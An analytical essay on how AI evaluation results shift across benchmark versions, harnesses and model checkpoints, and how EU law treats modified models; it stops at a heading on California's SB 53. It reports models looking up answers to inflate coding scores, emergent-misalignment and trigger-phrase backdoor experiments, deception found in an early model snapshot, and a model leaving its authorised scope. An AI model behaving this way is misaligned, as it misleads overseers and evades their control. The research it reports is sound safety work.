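METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then fits a curve of the model's success rate against that time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

The curve is close to the Rasch model. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the chance that a model with horizon h completes a task that takes a human time t is 1 / (1 + e^−β(log h − log t)). Here log h replaces ability and log t replaces difficulty. The main difference is the slope β, which METR fits separately for each model.

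Because the slopes differ, two models' curves can cross, which never happens in the Rasch model. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, a forum copy of METR's announcement, puts the model's 80% horizon at 27 minutes, below the 32 minutes of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, although Opus had a much longer 50% horizon. Which model was more capable depends on how reliable a user needs it to be.

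In January 2026, METR replaced its set of tasks and the software that runs them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives enough detail to compare Opus 4.5's results before and after the change.

| Tasks | Software | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 289 minutes (4 h 49 min) |
| Old | New | 270 minutes |
| New | New | 320 minutes |

The differences are small compared with the uncertainty, since the last estimate has a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. Estimates for other models changed more. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance, and acknowledges a "slight change in the quantity being estimated".

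If the old and new scales differed only in their zeros, every horizon would have changed by the same factor, because adding a constant to a logarithm multiplies the original number. Instead, some horizons rose and others fell, so no single linking constant would reconcile the two sets of estimates. Chance may explain some of that. METR dealt with this by running 14 models on the new version, which is better than converting old scores by formula. It could not run all 33 models on the old list because some were no longer publicly available.

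The new estimates also show a faster trend, with horizons doubling every 131 days since 2023 rather than every 165. Combining old figures for early models with new figures for recent ones would mix real progress with the effect of changing the test.

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its statistics. Its software had included a penalty that slightly flattened every curve, which raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% without the models answering any new questions, which would put Opus 4.5 between 256 and 320 minutes.

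METR has also checked for leaks by leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR suspects that a handful of tasks on which Opus 4.6 happened to do very well had a large effect on the result. This is plausible because the model seems good at that type of task in general, but an outsider can't easily distinguish this explanation from a leak. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now carries a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

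FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, changed because many of its problems contained errors. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that on 12 June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. In the hardest tier, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. If every one of those 19 faults had made a right answer count as wrong, someone who solved every problem correctly would have scored 62% on the old version of that tier.

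When Epoch ran a selection of notable models on the corrected set, scores rose but the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's posts. So the old scores are still some evidence of which model was better, but subtracting an old score from a new one will overstate the progress.

A test can stop measuring the same capability even if nobody edits it, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. The test gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project and runs automatic checks on its fix. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. The questions were public, and OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. The checks were also faulty. Useful Machines, a blog that summarises OpenAI's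 audit, reports that 59.4% of the 138 problems audited had material flaws. OpenAI had chosen problems that one of its models did not consistently solve, so the share in the whole test may be lower.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation within months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post about a separate audit of the whole set, classifies 15–24% of the tasks as unsolvable. Some checks, for example, required the exact class names that the original programmers used.

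Models could also look up the answers. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, describes a study by Cursor, which makes a programming tool. In 63% of the successful attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max, the model had found the fix in the project's history or on the web. When Cursor closed off the history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If up to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable from the bug report, a model that didn't look up answers could hardly score much above 76–85%, so 87.1% should have looked suspicious. The same model answered the same questions both times, but only the lower score mainly measures programming.

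### The model or the model with its harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's newest model, Astra, on the same private games. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it selects. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

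The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

OpenAI had raised the issue in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% once OpenAI switched on retained reasoning and condensed conversations. Without them, the model had to work out the game again at every move. OpenAI argues that testers should use the same settings as its own products. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but the mechanism it describes is easy to believe.

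Harding and Sharadin's account supports using the higher score. They identify a model with its weights and architecture, and treat everything else as background conditions, like the lighting in the room where Kevin inspects vases. A capability requires success under some set of conditions, so failing in poor light doesn't show that Kevin lacks it. They also argue that using one harness for every model isn't automatically fair, because it may hinder some models more than others.

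That argument needs a limit, since a harness containing a ready-made puzzle solver would let almost any model succeed. One check is to put a weaker model in the same kind of harness. GPT-5.6 Sol had the two features that helped Astra and still reached only 38.3%, though on different games, so the harness alone can't explain Astra's result. A set-up called PRO-LONG is harder to classify, because it let Astra run code, and Astra wrote its own maze solvers and game simulators. ARC Prize regards those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human testers had no such tools.

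ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it serves a different purpose, comparing models through one simple interface that favours no provider. ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It now publishes both scores with labels.

Without the labels, people mistakenly compare scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage had set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, still a very large gain. The higher scores may also hide differences between models. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims nearly full marks for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in the Strands harness, against 30.16% without it. If that is right, two models more than 30 points apart in the Standard harness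 score almost the same in harnesses that suit them.

A customer may care about what the deployed model can do rather than about either score. Harding and Sharadin allow for abilities that belong to a model in a particular deployment, where the provider has fixed the harness and the filters. With a perfect filter, the model could still produce harmful text, but the filtered service could not. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share their weights but differ in roughly this way.

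### High, Critical and other categories

Developers also place models in named categories of ability. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has levels called High and Critical, and Anthropic uses the labels CB-1 and CB-2 for chemical and biological weapons thresholds. Such a category could be defined by a test score, an example of the threat, or a description in words.

A score is the easiest threshold to apply and the least durable. If a developer had set the threshold for some level at 80% on SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 Max would have met it with access to the project history but not without it. An example of a threat, such as a known cyberattack that the model must be able to repeat, needs a stated relation and tolerance, like the reference examples discussed earlier. A definition can still apply after every test has been replaced, but somebody has to judge whether a model meets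 it.

OpenAI's capability levels seem to be set by written definitions, with test scores as evidence that a model has reached them. Its audit of SWE-bench Pro warns that flawed tests can give a false picture of capabilities, and includes Preparedness Framework decisions among those that depend on accurate measurement. If scores defined the levels, a score could not be wrong about a model's level, and the warning would not make sense.

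The definition of a capability level can also change. The first Preparedness Framework, of December 2023, had four levels, from Low to Critical, and one way for a model to reach High in hacking was to develop exploits for well-defended targets without human help. The April 2025 version kept only High and Critical, and changed the test for High to whether a model removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating them from start to finish. A model that automated a great many ordinary attacks might be High under the 2025 version but not under the 2023 one. So "High" in a 2024 document may not mean the same thing as "High" in a later one.

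Anthropic's labels changed more visibly. Its 2025 policy used thresholds called CBRN-3 and CBRN-4, where the R and N stand for radiological and nuclear. A finding about CB-2 carries over to CBRN-4 only if someone compares the two definitions and shows that they describe the same capability, much as a test maker must link two scales before comparing scores.

Weapons thresholds add a further difficulty because they largely concern what people could do with a model's help. Harding and Sharadin distinguish "the model can do X" from "a user can do X using the model", and leave the second for separate work. A model might help a student a good deal but add little to what a trained virologist can already do, so two studies could put the same model in different categories because they recruited different people.

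## When a test result carries over to the next checkpoint

A developer that has measured something about R1, or placed it in a category such as High, usually wants the finding to hold for R1.1 too. Suppose a tester finds that checkpoint C has property P, such as refusing 95% of a list of dangerous requests. What justifies saying that the next checkpoint, D, also has P?

If C and D have matching hashes, they are the same file, and the test result carries over apart from any differences in how the file is served. If the tester runs the same test on D, no inference from C is needed. The difficulty arises when D differs from C and nobody has repeated the test. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a common case, in which an auditor certifies a model before its release and customers later want to know whether the certificate covers the system they are using. If the model's name can refer to different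 checkpoints over time, the auditor has to repeat the audit on a fixed schedule or treat every answer as possibly coming from an uncertified system. Even someone who knows which two checkpoints are involved needs a reason to expect them to share P.

### A bound on how far a score can move

One good reason would be that the two checkpoints give almost the same answers. Total variation distance, written ε, measures how much their answer probabilities differ on a given input. It is the largest gap, over all sets of possible answers, between the probability that C's answer falls in the set and the probability that D's does. It is 0 if the checkpoints have identical probabilities and 1 if they have no possible answers in common.

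Suppose C answers a question "yes" 60% of the time, "no" 30% of the time, and refuses 10% of the time, while D answers "yes" 50% of the time, "no" 30%, and refuses 20%. The largest gap is 10 points, so ε is 0.1.

Suppose a marking rule gives each answer y a score s(y) between 0 and 1. If C gives the answer with probability p(y) and D with probability q(y), C's expected score minus D's is the sum of s(y) × (p(y) − q(y)) over all answers. The differences p(y) − q(y) add up to ε over the answers that C gives more often, and therefore to −ε over the answers that D gives more often, because each checkpoint's probabilities total 1. The sum reaches its maximum, ε, when every answer in the first group scores 1 and every answer in the second scores 0, and its minimum, −ε, when those scores are swapped.

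So the expected scores differ by at most ε, whatever the marking rule. Over a whole test, they differ by at most the average ε of its questions. If C's true refusal rate is 95% and the average ε is 0.02, D's true refusal rate is between 93% and 97%.

The bound would be most useful for tests that need expensive human marking, but using it requires an estimate of ε. A developer with both sets of weights can get one without marking anything. The developer has C write a sample of answers and looks up the probabilities p and q that C and the other checkpoint give each answer. The estimate is the average of 1 − q/p, counted as zero whenever q is larger than p. An outsider who sees only text can't do this, and counting identical answers doesn't help, because ten long answers from a single model will usually all be different. Passing Model Equality Testing doesn't show that ε is small either. In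 the earlier example of "red car" and "blue van", the MMD was zero although the two models never gave the same answer, so ε was 1.

A developer that does estimate ε may find it too large to be useful, because small differences build up over a long answer. If the two checkpoints' next-token probabilities differ by a total variation distance of at most δ at each step, ε for an answer of T tokens can be as high as 1 − (1 − δ)^T. With δ at 0.001 and 1,000 tokens, that is 63%, so a score of 80% on C could in principle fall to 17% on D. The score might barely change, though, since two models can word the same correct answer differently. A small ε is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a score to carry over.

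The bound also covers only the inputs used to estimate ε. Like any sampled test, it can miss a hidden trigger phrase, and ordinary training can unintentionally leave a similar gap. If the developer trains R1.1 mainly on hacking tasks, its general-knowledge answers may hardly change, so a small ε on those questions would not show whether its hacking ability had changed.

### Two releases that differed from the tested version

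In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a version of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports a score of 75.7% within a $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium.

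Missing answers explain little of the drop at the medium setting. The model answered 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong, so correct answers to all seven would have raised the score to 60% at most. At the high setting, the model returned only 37 answers, 82% of them correct, so its full score could have been anywhere from about 30% to 93%, depending on the other 63 puzzles. Earlier answers tended to be more accurate than later ones. ARC Prize kept the high-setting result off its leaderboard because the model had answered too few puzzles.

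OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. The released o3 could also take in images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products and gave it less computing power to answer with. OpenAI said it had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset and had not trained the released model on it directly. Since all of this changed at once, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the drop came from the weights and how much from the reduced computing power. The December scores may have been accurate for the system ARC Prize tested, but the 75.7% would have overstated the released o3's score by 23 to 35 points.

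Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, also released in April 2025, is a clearer case of different training. It ranked second on LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the version on the site was an "experimental chat version", and the published version later ranked 32nd.

The experimental version wrote longer answers, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. Presentation explains some of its success, because the experimental version fell from second to fifth when LMArena adjusted for style. The fall to 32nd may be less dramatic than it looks, since score differences between models are often marginal, according to The Decoder.

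Meta had labelled the entry "Experimental", and according to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. In a statement quoted by Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a set of technical notes, advises anyone citing a leaderboard to check that the system listed is the released checkpoint.

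LMArena (2025) now lists only models the public can use. If people voted on a model before its release, LMArena marks the score as preliminary until the model has enough fresh votes. This rule is useful even when the tested and released weights are identical, because developers may test several variants privately before releasing one. Suppose a developer enters ten equally good variants, and chance typically moves each score by about 10 points. The highest-scoring one will on average score about 15 points above its true level. Fresh votes on that variant remove the advantage.

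### Three successes and six

AISI tested both checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview. The newer one took over "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier one. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.37, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

If the two checkpoints had the same chance of success, their 9 successes in 20 attempts would be equally likely to fall in any of 167,960 arrangements. In 25,200 of these, or 15%, exactly three successes fall in the first ten attempts. Adding the more lopsided splits (two and seven, one and eight, none and nine) gives 31,060, or 18.5%. Splits at least as lopsided in the other direction are equally common, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.37.

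These runs alone therefore don't show whether the checkpoints differ. A standard 95% interval for the newer checkpoint's advantage runs from about −12 to +60 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%, AISI would need between 40 and 50 attempts with each checkpoint. At AISI's budget of up to 100 million tokens an attempt, that could take 4 to 5 billion tokens per checkpoint.

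On the other network, "Cooling Tower", the earlier checkpoint never succeeded and the newer one succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI does not give the number of earlier attempts. If there were ten, the p-value is 0.21, and an exact test on the two networks together gives about 0.07. The combined result is stronger evidence of improvement, but it still misses the usual 5% threshold.

Ten failures are also weak evidence of inability, since a model that succeeds a quarter of the time will fail ten times in a row in about 6% of cases. A single success, by contrast, is enough to show that a checkpoint can complete the course. AISI warned in its first post that the model's failure on "Cooling Tower" did not necessarily show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck on the ordinary computer systems.

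Counting only complete takeovers also discards information. The earlier checkpoint finished an average of 22 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones", and comparing the steps completed in each run could reveal a difference that doesn't show up in ten pass-or-fail results. A test can also be too easy to show improvement. AISI reports that Mythos Preview completed its six longest separate hacking tasks every time, so no later checkpoint could score higher on them.

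### Why safety results carry over less well

Further training often leaves a model's abilities in place, and even an ability that seems lost may come back with a little more training. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in C should therefore presume that D has it too, unless there is good evidence that it doesn't. A model's behavior towards users is less stable, because a small amount of training can change it in many unrelated situations.

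In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. The model also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as arguing that AI should enslave humans. It did so in about 20% of its answers to a small set of selected questions, while the original GPT-4o never did.

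In the training data for a control experiment, the assistant wrote the same kind of insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a security class. This training did not have the same effect, so the insecure code alone can't explain the change. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. The model then gave malicious answers mostly when the phrase was present, so a tester who didn't know the phrase could easily have concluded that the model's behavior had not changed.

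Later work suggests that the effect is not limited to code or to GPT-4o. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced it by training models, some with only half a billion weights, on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also produced it with reinforcement learning, and found that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples could restore good behaviour.

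These experiments used deliberately bad training data, and their most striking percentages come from questions the researchers chose for bringing out the problem. The experiments show that narrow training can change a model's behavior broadly, but they don't measure how often a developer's ordinary updates do so.

Problems also appear and disappear during commercial development. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes how Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found so much deception in an early snapshot that it advised against releasing that version. Anthropic trained the model further and reported that the final version had the problem much less, so applying the early finding to the released model would have overstated its deception.

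In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra earlier that month. The two models are probably closely related, judging by their version numbers, but the numbers don't show how much training separated them. OpenAI found the problem by testing the new model, and its decision to release GPT-6 Astra would have been a poor guide to whether GPT-6.1 was ready.

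### When developers test again

The leading developers' first safety frameworks tied new tests to the amount of training, measured in "effective compute". This is the computing power used for training, adjusted for better methods that get more out of the same power.

| Developer | Early rule for testing again | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | A system card with each release, a Risk Report every 3–6 months, and an extra analysis for a "significantly more capable" model |
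| OpenAI | Every doubling of effective compute during training | Tests for each deployment that its framework covers |
| Google DeepMind | Every sixfold increase in effective compute, and every three months of progress in fine-tuning | An assessment at first external release, and another for later versions with meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance |

The early Anthropic rule included an explicit rationale for how long a test result should remain valid. Anthropic meant its tests to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. A model that only just passed could then increase its effective compute fourfold before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below that level.

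Anthropic's October 2024 review, recorded in Anthropic (2026), found that the tests in one area had not been designed to show the sixfold buffer. The company's techniques could not confidently predict such a margin, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. One round of tests had also finished three days late, and Anthropic extended the interval between rounds to six months to avoid rushing.

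Training compute also became a worse guide to ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities "without as much training" as before, which lets the company release better models more often. OpenAI therefore relies on automated tests that it can run for each release, and occasionally checks them with deeper studies. The framework covers new frontier models, as well as incremental updates and distilled models if their capabilities increase unexpectedly.

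Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, effective 8 July) requires an unscheduled risk analysis when the company publicly deploys a model it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. The company must also do one within 30 days of finding that a model used internally could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly". Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together if it can justify the grouping, and EU rules have a comparable exemption for "similarly safe" models.

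The difficulty with all these rules is that a developer needs some evidence about D to decide whether D is capable enough to need testing. A reasonable solution is to run cheap tests on every version and more expensive ones when the cheap tests show a gain, much as drug regulators start with laboratory comparisons. But tests for capability gains can miss a change in conduct, because a model can become malicious without becoming more capable. For ordinary updates, the safety tests that accompany each release therefore matter more than the capability trigger.

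OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound, since better tools or prompts may later bring out more. When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risks, it also records foreseeable conditions under which its reasons may no longer hold. This record is useful because later readers can see which changes should make them reconsider whether an earlier result still applies.

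Developers also test models during training, and a result can change a decision before release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking.

### What system cards disclose

Anthropic publishes a system card with each model release. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI plans to publish its capability and safeguard reports with each launch. To apply the results to a released model, a reader needs to know which checkpoint each test used.

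The o1 system card is unusually clear about which tests used which checkpoint. OpenAI tested for the most dangerous abilities on the near-final checkpoint, and outside testers used the same one when they tried to provoke harmful behaviour. OpenAI ran its standard tests for disallowed content on the released checkpoint. Testing everyday refusals on the final version makes sense, because conduct can shift with little training. Carrying over the capability results is easier to defend if the last stage of training was as minor as OpenAI claimed. The outside testers' findings are the hardest to justify carrying over, because they also concern conduct.

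The Claude Opus 4 system card discusses problems in early snapshots as well as the final model, and the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains which safeguards were on during which tests. Neither gives outsiders a way to check that the system now in use is the one Anthropic tested. Ristea and Mavroudis make the same criticism of system cards generally.

In late December 2025, reports emerged that the Grok chatbot could generate sexualised images of minors, and authorities in Europe and the United States responded. It remains unclear which version produced the images and which version its developer, xAI, deployed to fix the problem, so a test of the fixed version would be hard to compare with the original failure.

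A developer could make its model cards more useful by publishing the hash of each tested checkpoint, the amount of training that followed, and the tests it repeated on the released version. The hash of a large weights file reveals practically nothing about its contents, so the developer could publish it and keep the weights secret. Outsiders would need attestation to confirm that the served system uses that file, but an auditor with access to the developer's servers could check immediately.

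## Where the law separates a new version from a new model

A developer that trains R1 further may also need to know whether the law counts R1.1 as a new model. The answer can determine who has to write the safety documents, whether outsiders must test the model, and when the duties begin.

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The rules apply mainly to the provider, the company that develops a model and puts it on the European market under its own name. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

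The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the result. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) are meant to fill this gap. They aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026, that enforcement has included fines.

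### One pretraining run, one model

Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of its large pretraining run. The model remains the same model through any later changes its provider makes or has others make, before or after release. This applies the common-origin reading of descent to the work of one company. If R1's developer also makes R1-q and R1.1, they are the same model as Base and R1. Rerun and R2 begin with new pretraining runs, so they are new models.

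The Commission reads "model" broadly because developers distil, quantise and merge models in overlapping steps, which makes it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. This reading works for quantisation, but distilled and merged models are harder to classify. Student has its own weights, so it could be either a stage in R1's development or a model with its own pretraining run. If the developer merged R1 with R2, the rule wouldn't settle which of the two the merged model continues.

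A different rule applies when another company modifies a model. That company becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Suppose the original model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. A third of that is 2 × 10²⁵.

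| Who trains the model further | Operations added | Result under the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| The original provider | 3 × 10²⁵ | Still the same model |
| An outsider | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | The outsider does not become a provider |
| An outsider | 3 × 10²⁵ | The outsider becomes the provider of the modified model |
| An outsider who can't learn or estimate the original figure | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | The outsider becomes the provider of the modified model |

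The last row follows from a fallback rule. If an outsider can't be expected to know the original's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk becomes a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. As a result, if two companies made the same modification, it could be that only the one with less information would become a provider.

An outsider that becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk by modifying it also takes on the duties for systemic risk and must notify the Commission. The new provider's documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data need to cover only the modification. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold for becoming a provider.

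### Why one change can get two answers

The Commission reasons that a modification this large will probably change a model enough for authorities and business customers to need new documents, and use enough new data to raise copyright questions. Most importantly, the original provider can't reasonably foresee how the change would affect systemic risk, so the company making the change should have to assess that risk.

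The threshold is a fraction because training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of training examples. Training on the same extra data therefore takes about ten times as much compute for a model ten times larger. A fixed threshold would treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size.

The law can classify the same physical change differently depending on who makes it. Suppose the original provider and an outsider each train the model for a further 3 × 10²⁵ operations in exactly the same way and end up with identical files. The law treats the provider's result as the same model, but it treats the outsider as the provider of a modified one. The legal test therefore can't be a criterion of identity, because if one of two identical files is the same model as the original, so is the other.

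The rule makes more sense as a way of assigning responsibility. The provider already has a continuing duty to assess the risks of everything it develops from its pretraining run, so calling its latest version a new model would add little. An outsider who modifies the model has no such duty until the law assigns one. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, the final text explicitly applies the threshold only to outsiders.

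Treating all later versions as the same model creates a difficulty with compliance deadlines. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. A version released in 2026 would apparently get this longer deadline too, as long as it came from an older pretraining run.

The compute test also measures how much computation a change took, which can be a poor guide to its effect. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o malicious by training it on only 6,000 examples, which must have taken far less than a third of its original training compute. The Commission calls the threshold indicative and says it will assess cases individually, so it could still treat such a change as significant.

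Another problem arises when several outsiders modify the model in turn. If two companies each add 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, neither passes the threshold, even though together they add as much as the outsider in the table's third row.

### Safe reference models

Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the signatories, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote that chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

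In the chapter's glossary, one model can have many versions, and the meaning of "model" depends on context. In assessing systemic risk, it generally means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. In a comparison between models, it means a single version. These definitions avoid much of the confusion that surrounded the name Claude Mythos Preview, because a provider can't use a weak early version to represent the whole model's risk.

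Under the Code, a model can need a new assessment even if it still counts as the same model. Before releasing a deliberate change that materially alters what the model can do or tends to do, the provider must complete a full risk assessment and update its Model Report, the safety document it sends to the EU's AI Office. R1.1 could therefore count as the same model as R1 under the guidelines without R1's test results carrying over to it.

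The Code also allows a provider to do less for a new model if it compares well with a "safe reference model". The reference must meet three conditions:

- The provider has completed a full risk assessment of the model, found the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office a report. A model that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 doesn't need this.
- The provider knows enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a provider's own models.
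- There are no other reasonable grounds to think that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three more conditions. First, the provider foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm. Second, its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error, although the provider may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. Third, no known difference between the models, or anything else, gives reason to expect a material increase in risk. Providers must allow a wide enough margin for measurement errors and missing information.

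The comparison applies to one systemic risk at a time, so a model may qualify for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons.

| Usual duty | What changes for a similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|
| Have independent experts test the model | Not required for that risk |
| Give independent evaluators free access after release | Not required for that risk |
| Update the Model Report every six months, if the model is among the provider's most capable | Not required if the model qualifies on every identified risk |
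| Publish a summary of the Model Report where this would help manage the risks | Not required |

The provider still has to identify the new model's risks, run the benchmarks and justify the comparison in a Model Report. If the reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

"Similarly safe or safer" isn't symmetric, so it isn't an equivalence relation. A weak model can be safer than a strong one, in which case the strong one is neither similarly safe nor safer. This asymmetry makes sense because a regulator has no reason to demand more tests of a model just because it is less dangerous than the reference model. The relation seems most useful for small, cheap models that a developer releases alongside a more capable one.

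If one similarly safe model can serve as the reference for the next, a series of minor gains could add up to a large one. A reference must have been through the full risk assessment, but the Code appears to treat an assessment with exempted parts as a reduced form of that process, so it's unclear whether a model assessed that way qualifies. It would be safer to require every reference to have completed the assessment without exemptions.

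Meeting the benchmark condition is also weak evidence of how a model behaves. A provider must consider known differences in tendencies, but further training can change a model's behavior in ways nobody has looked for.

### Substantial modification

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. These rules cover the whole system and its purpose, so a system can count as new even when its model is unchanged. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the rules start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

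Before selling such a system, the provider has to put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" is a change that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. After such a change, the system counts as new and needs another assessment. If someone other than the provider makes the change, they become the provider.

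Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion, and adds new data and video analysis, the change is probably substantial. The answer is less clear if the retailer only retrains the system on the last twelve months of applications, which may change how accurate it is for different groups of people. Lowering the cut-off score for the shortlist can also change the risks, even if the code and training data stay the same.

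If the vendor swaps the underlying general-purpose model for a newer version, whether the swap counts as a substantial change depends largely on whether the first assessment anticipated it. Providers can therefore reduce the number of later changes that count as substantial by describing and assessing more of them at the start. The Act specifically allows this for systems that keep learning after release, provided the changes stay within the limits the provider set.

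Another of Schnurr's examples shows why it may not be enough to examine each system alone. One hospital system estimates how risky surgery is for a patient, and a second uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm after the operation. The first system's vendor retrains it under an approved plan and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The second system then receives scores distributed differently from those it was tested on, and may perform worse although nobody has changed it.

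Schnurr wants routine updates to stay outside the rule, but suggests that regulators might periodically check whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial change. Drug regulators already ask manufacturers to consider the combined effect of successive changes. Apple and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the project. Companies like these benefit from a high threshold, though the proposed check would work against that interest. As of June 2026, the AI Office had not yet issued its guidance on substantial modification.

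### California's SB 53

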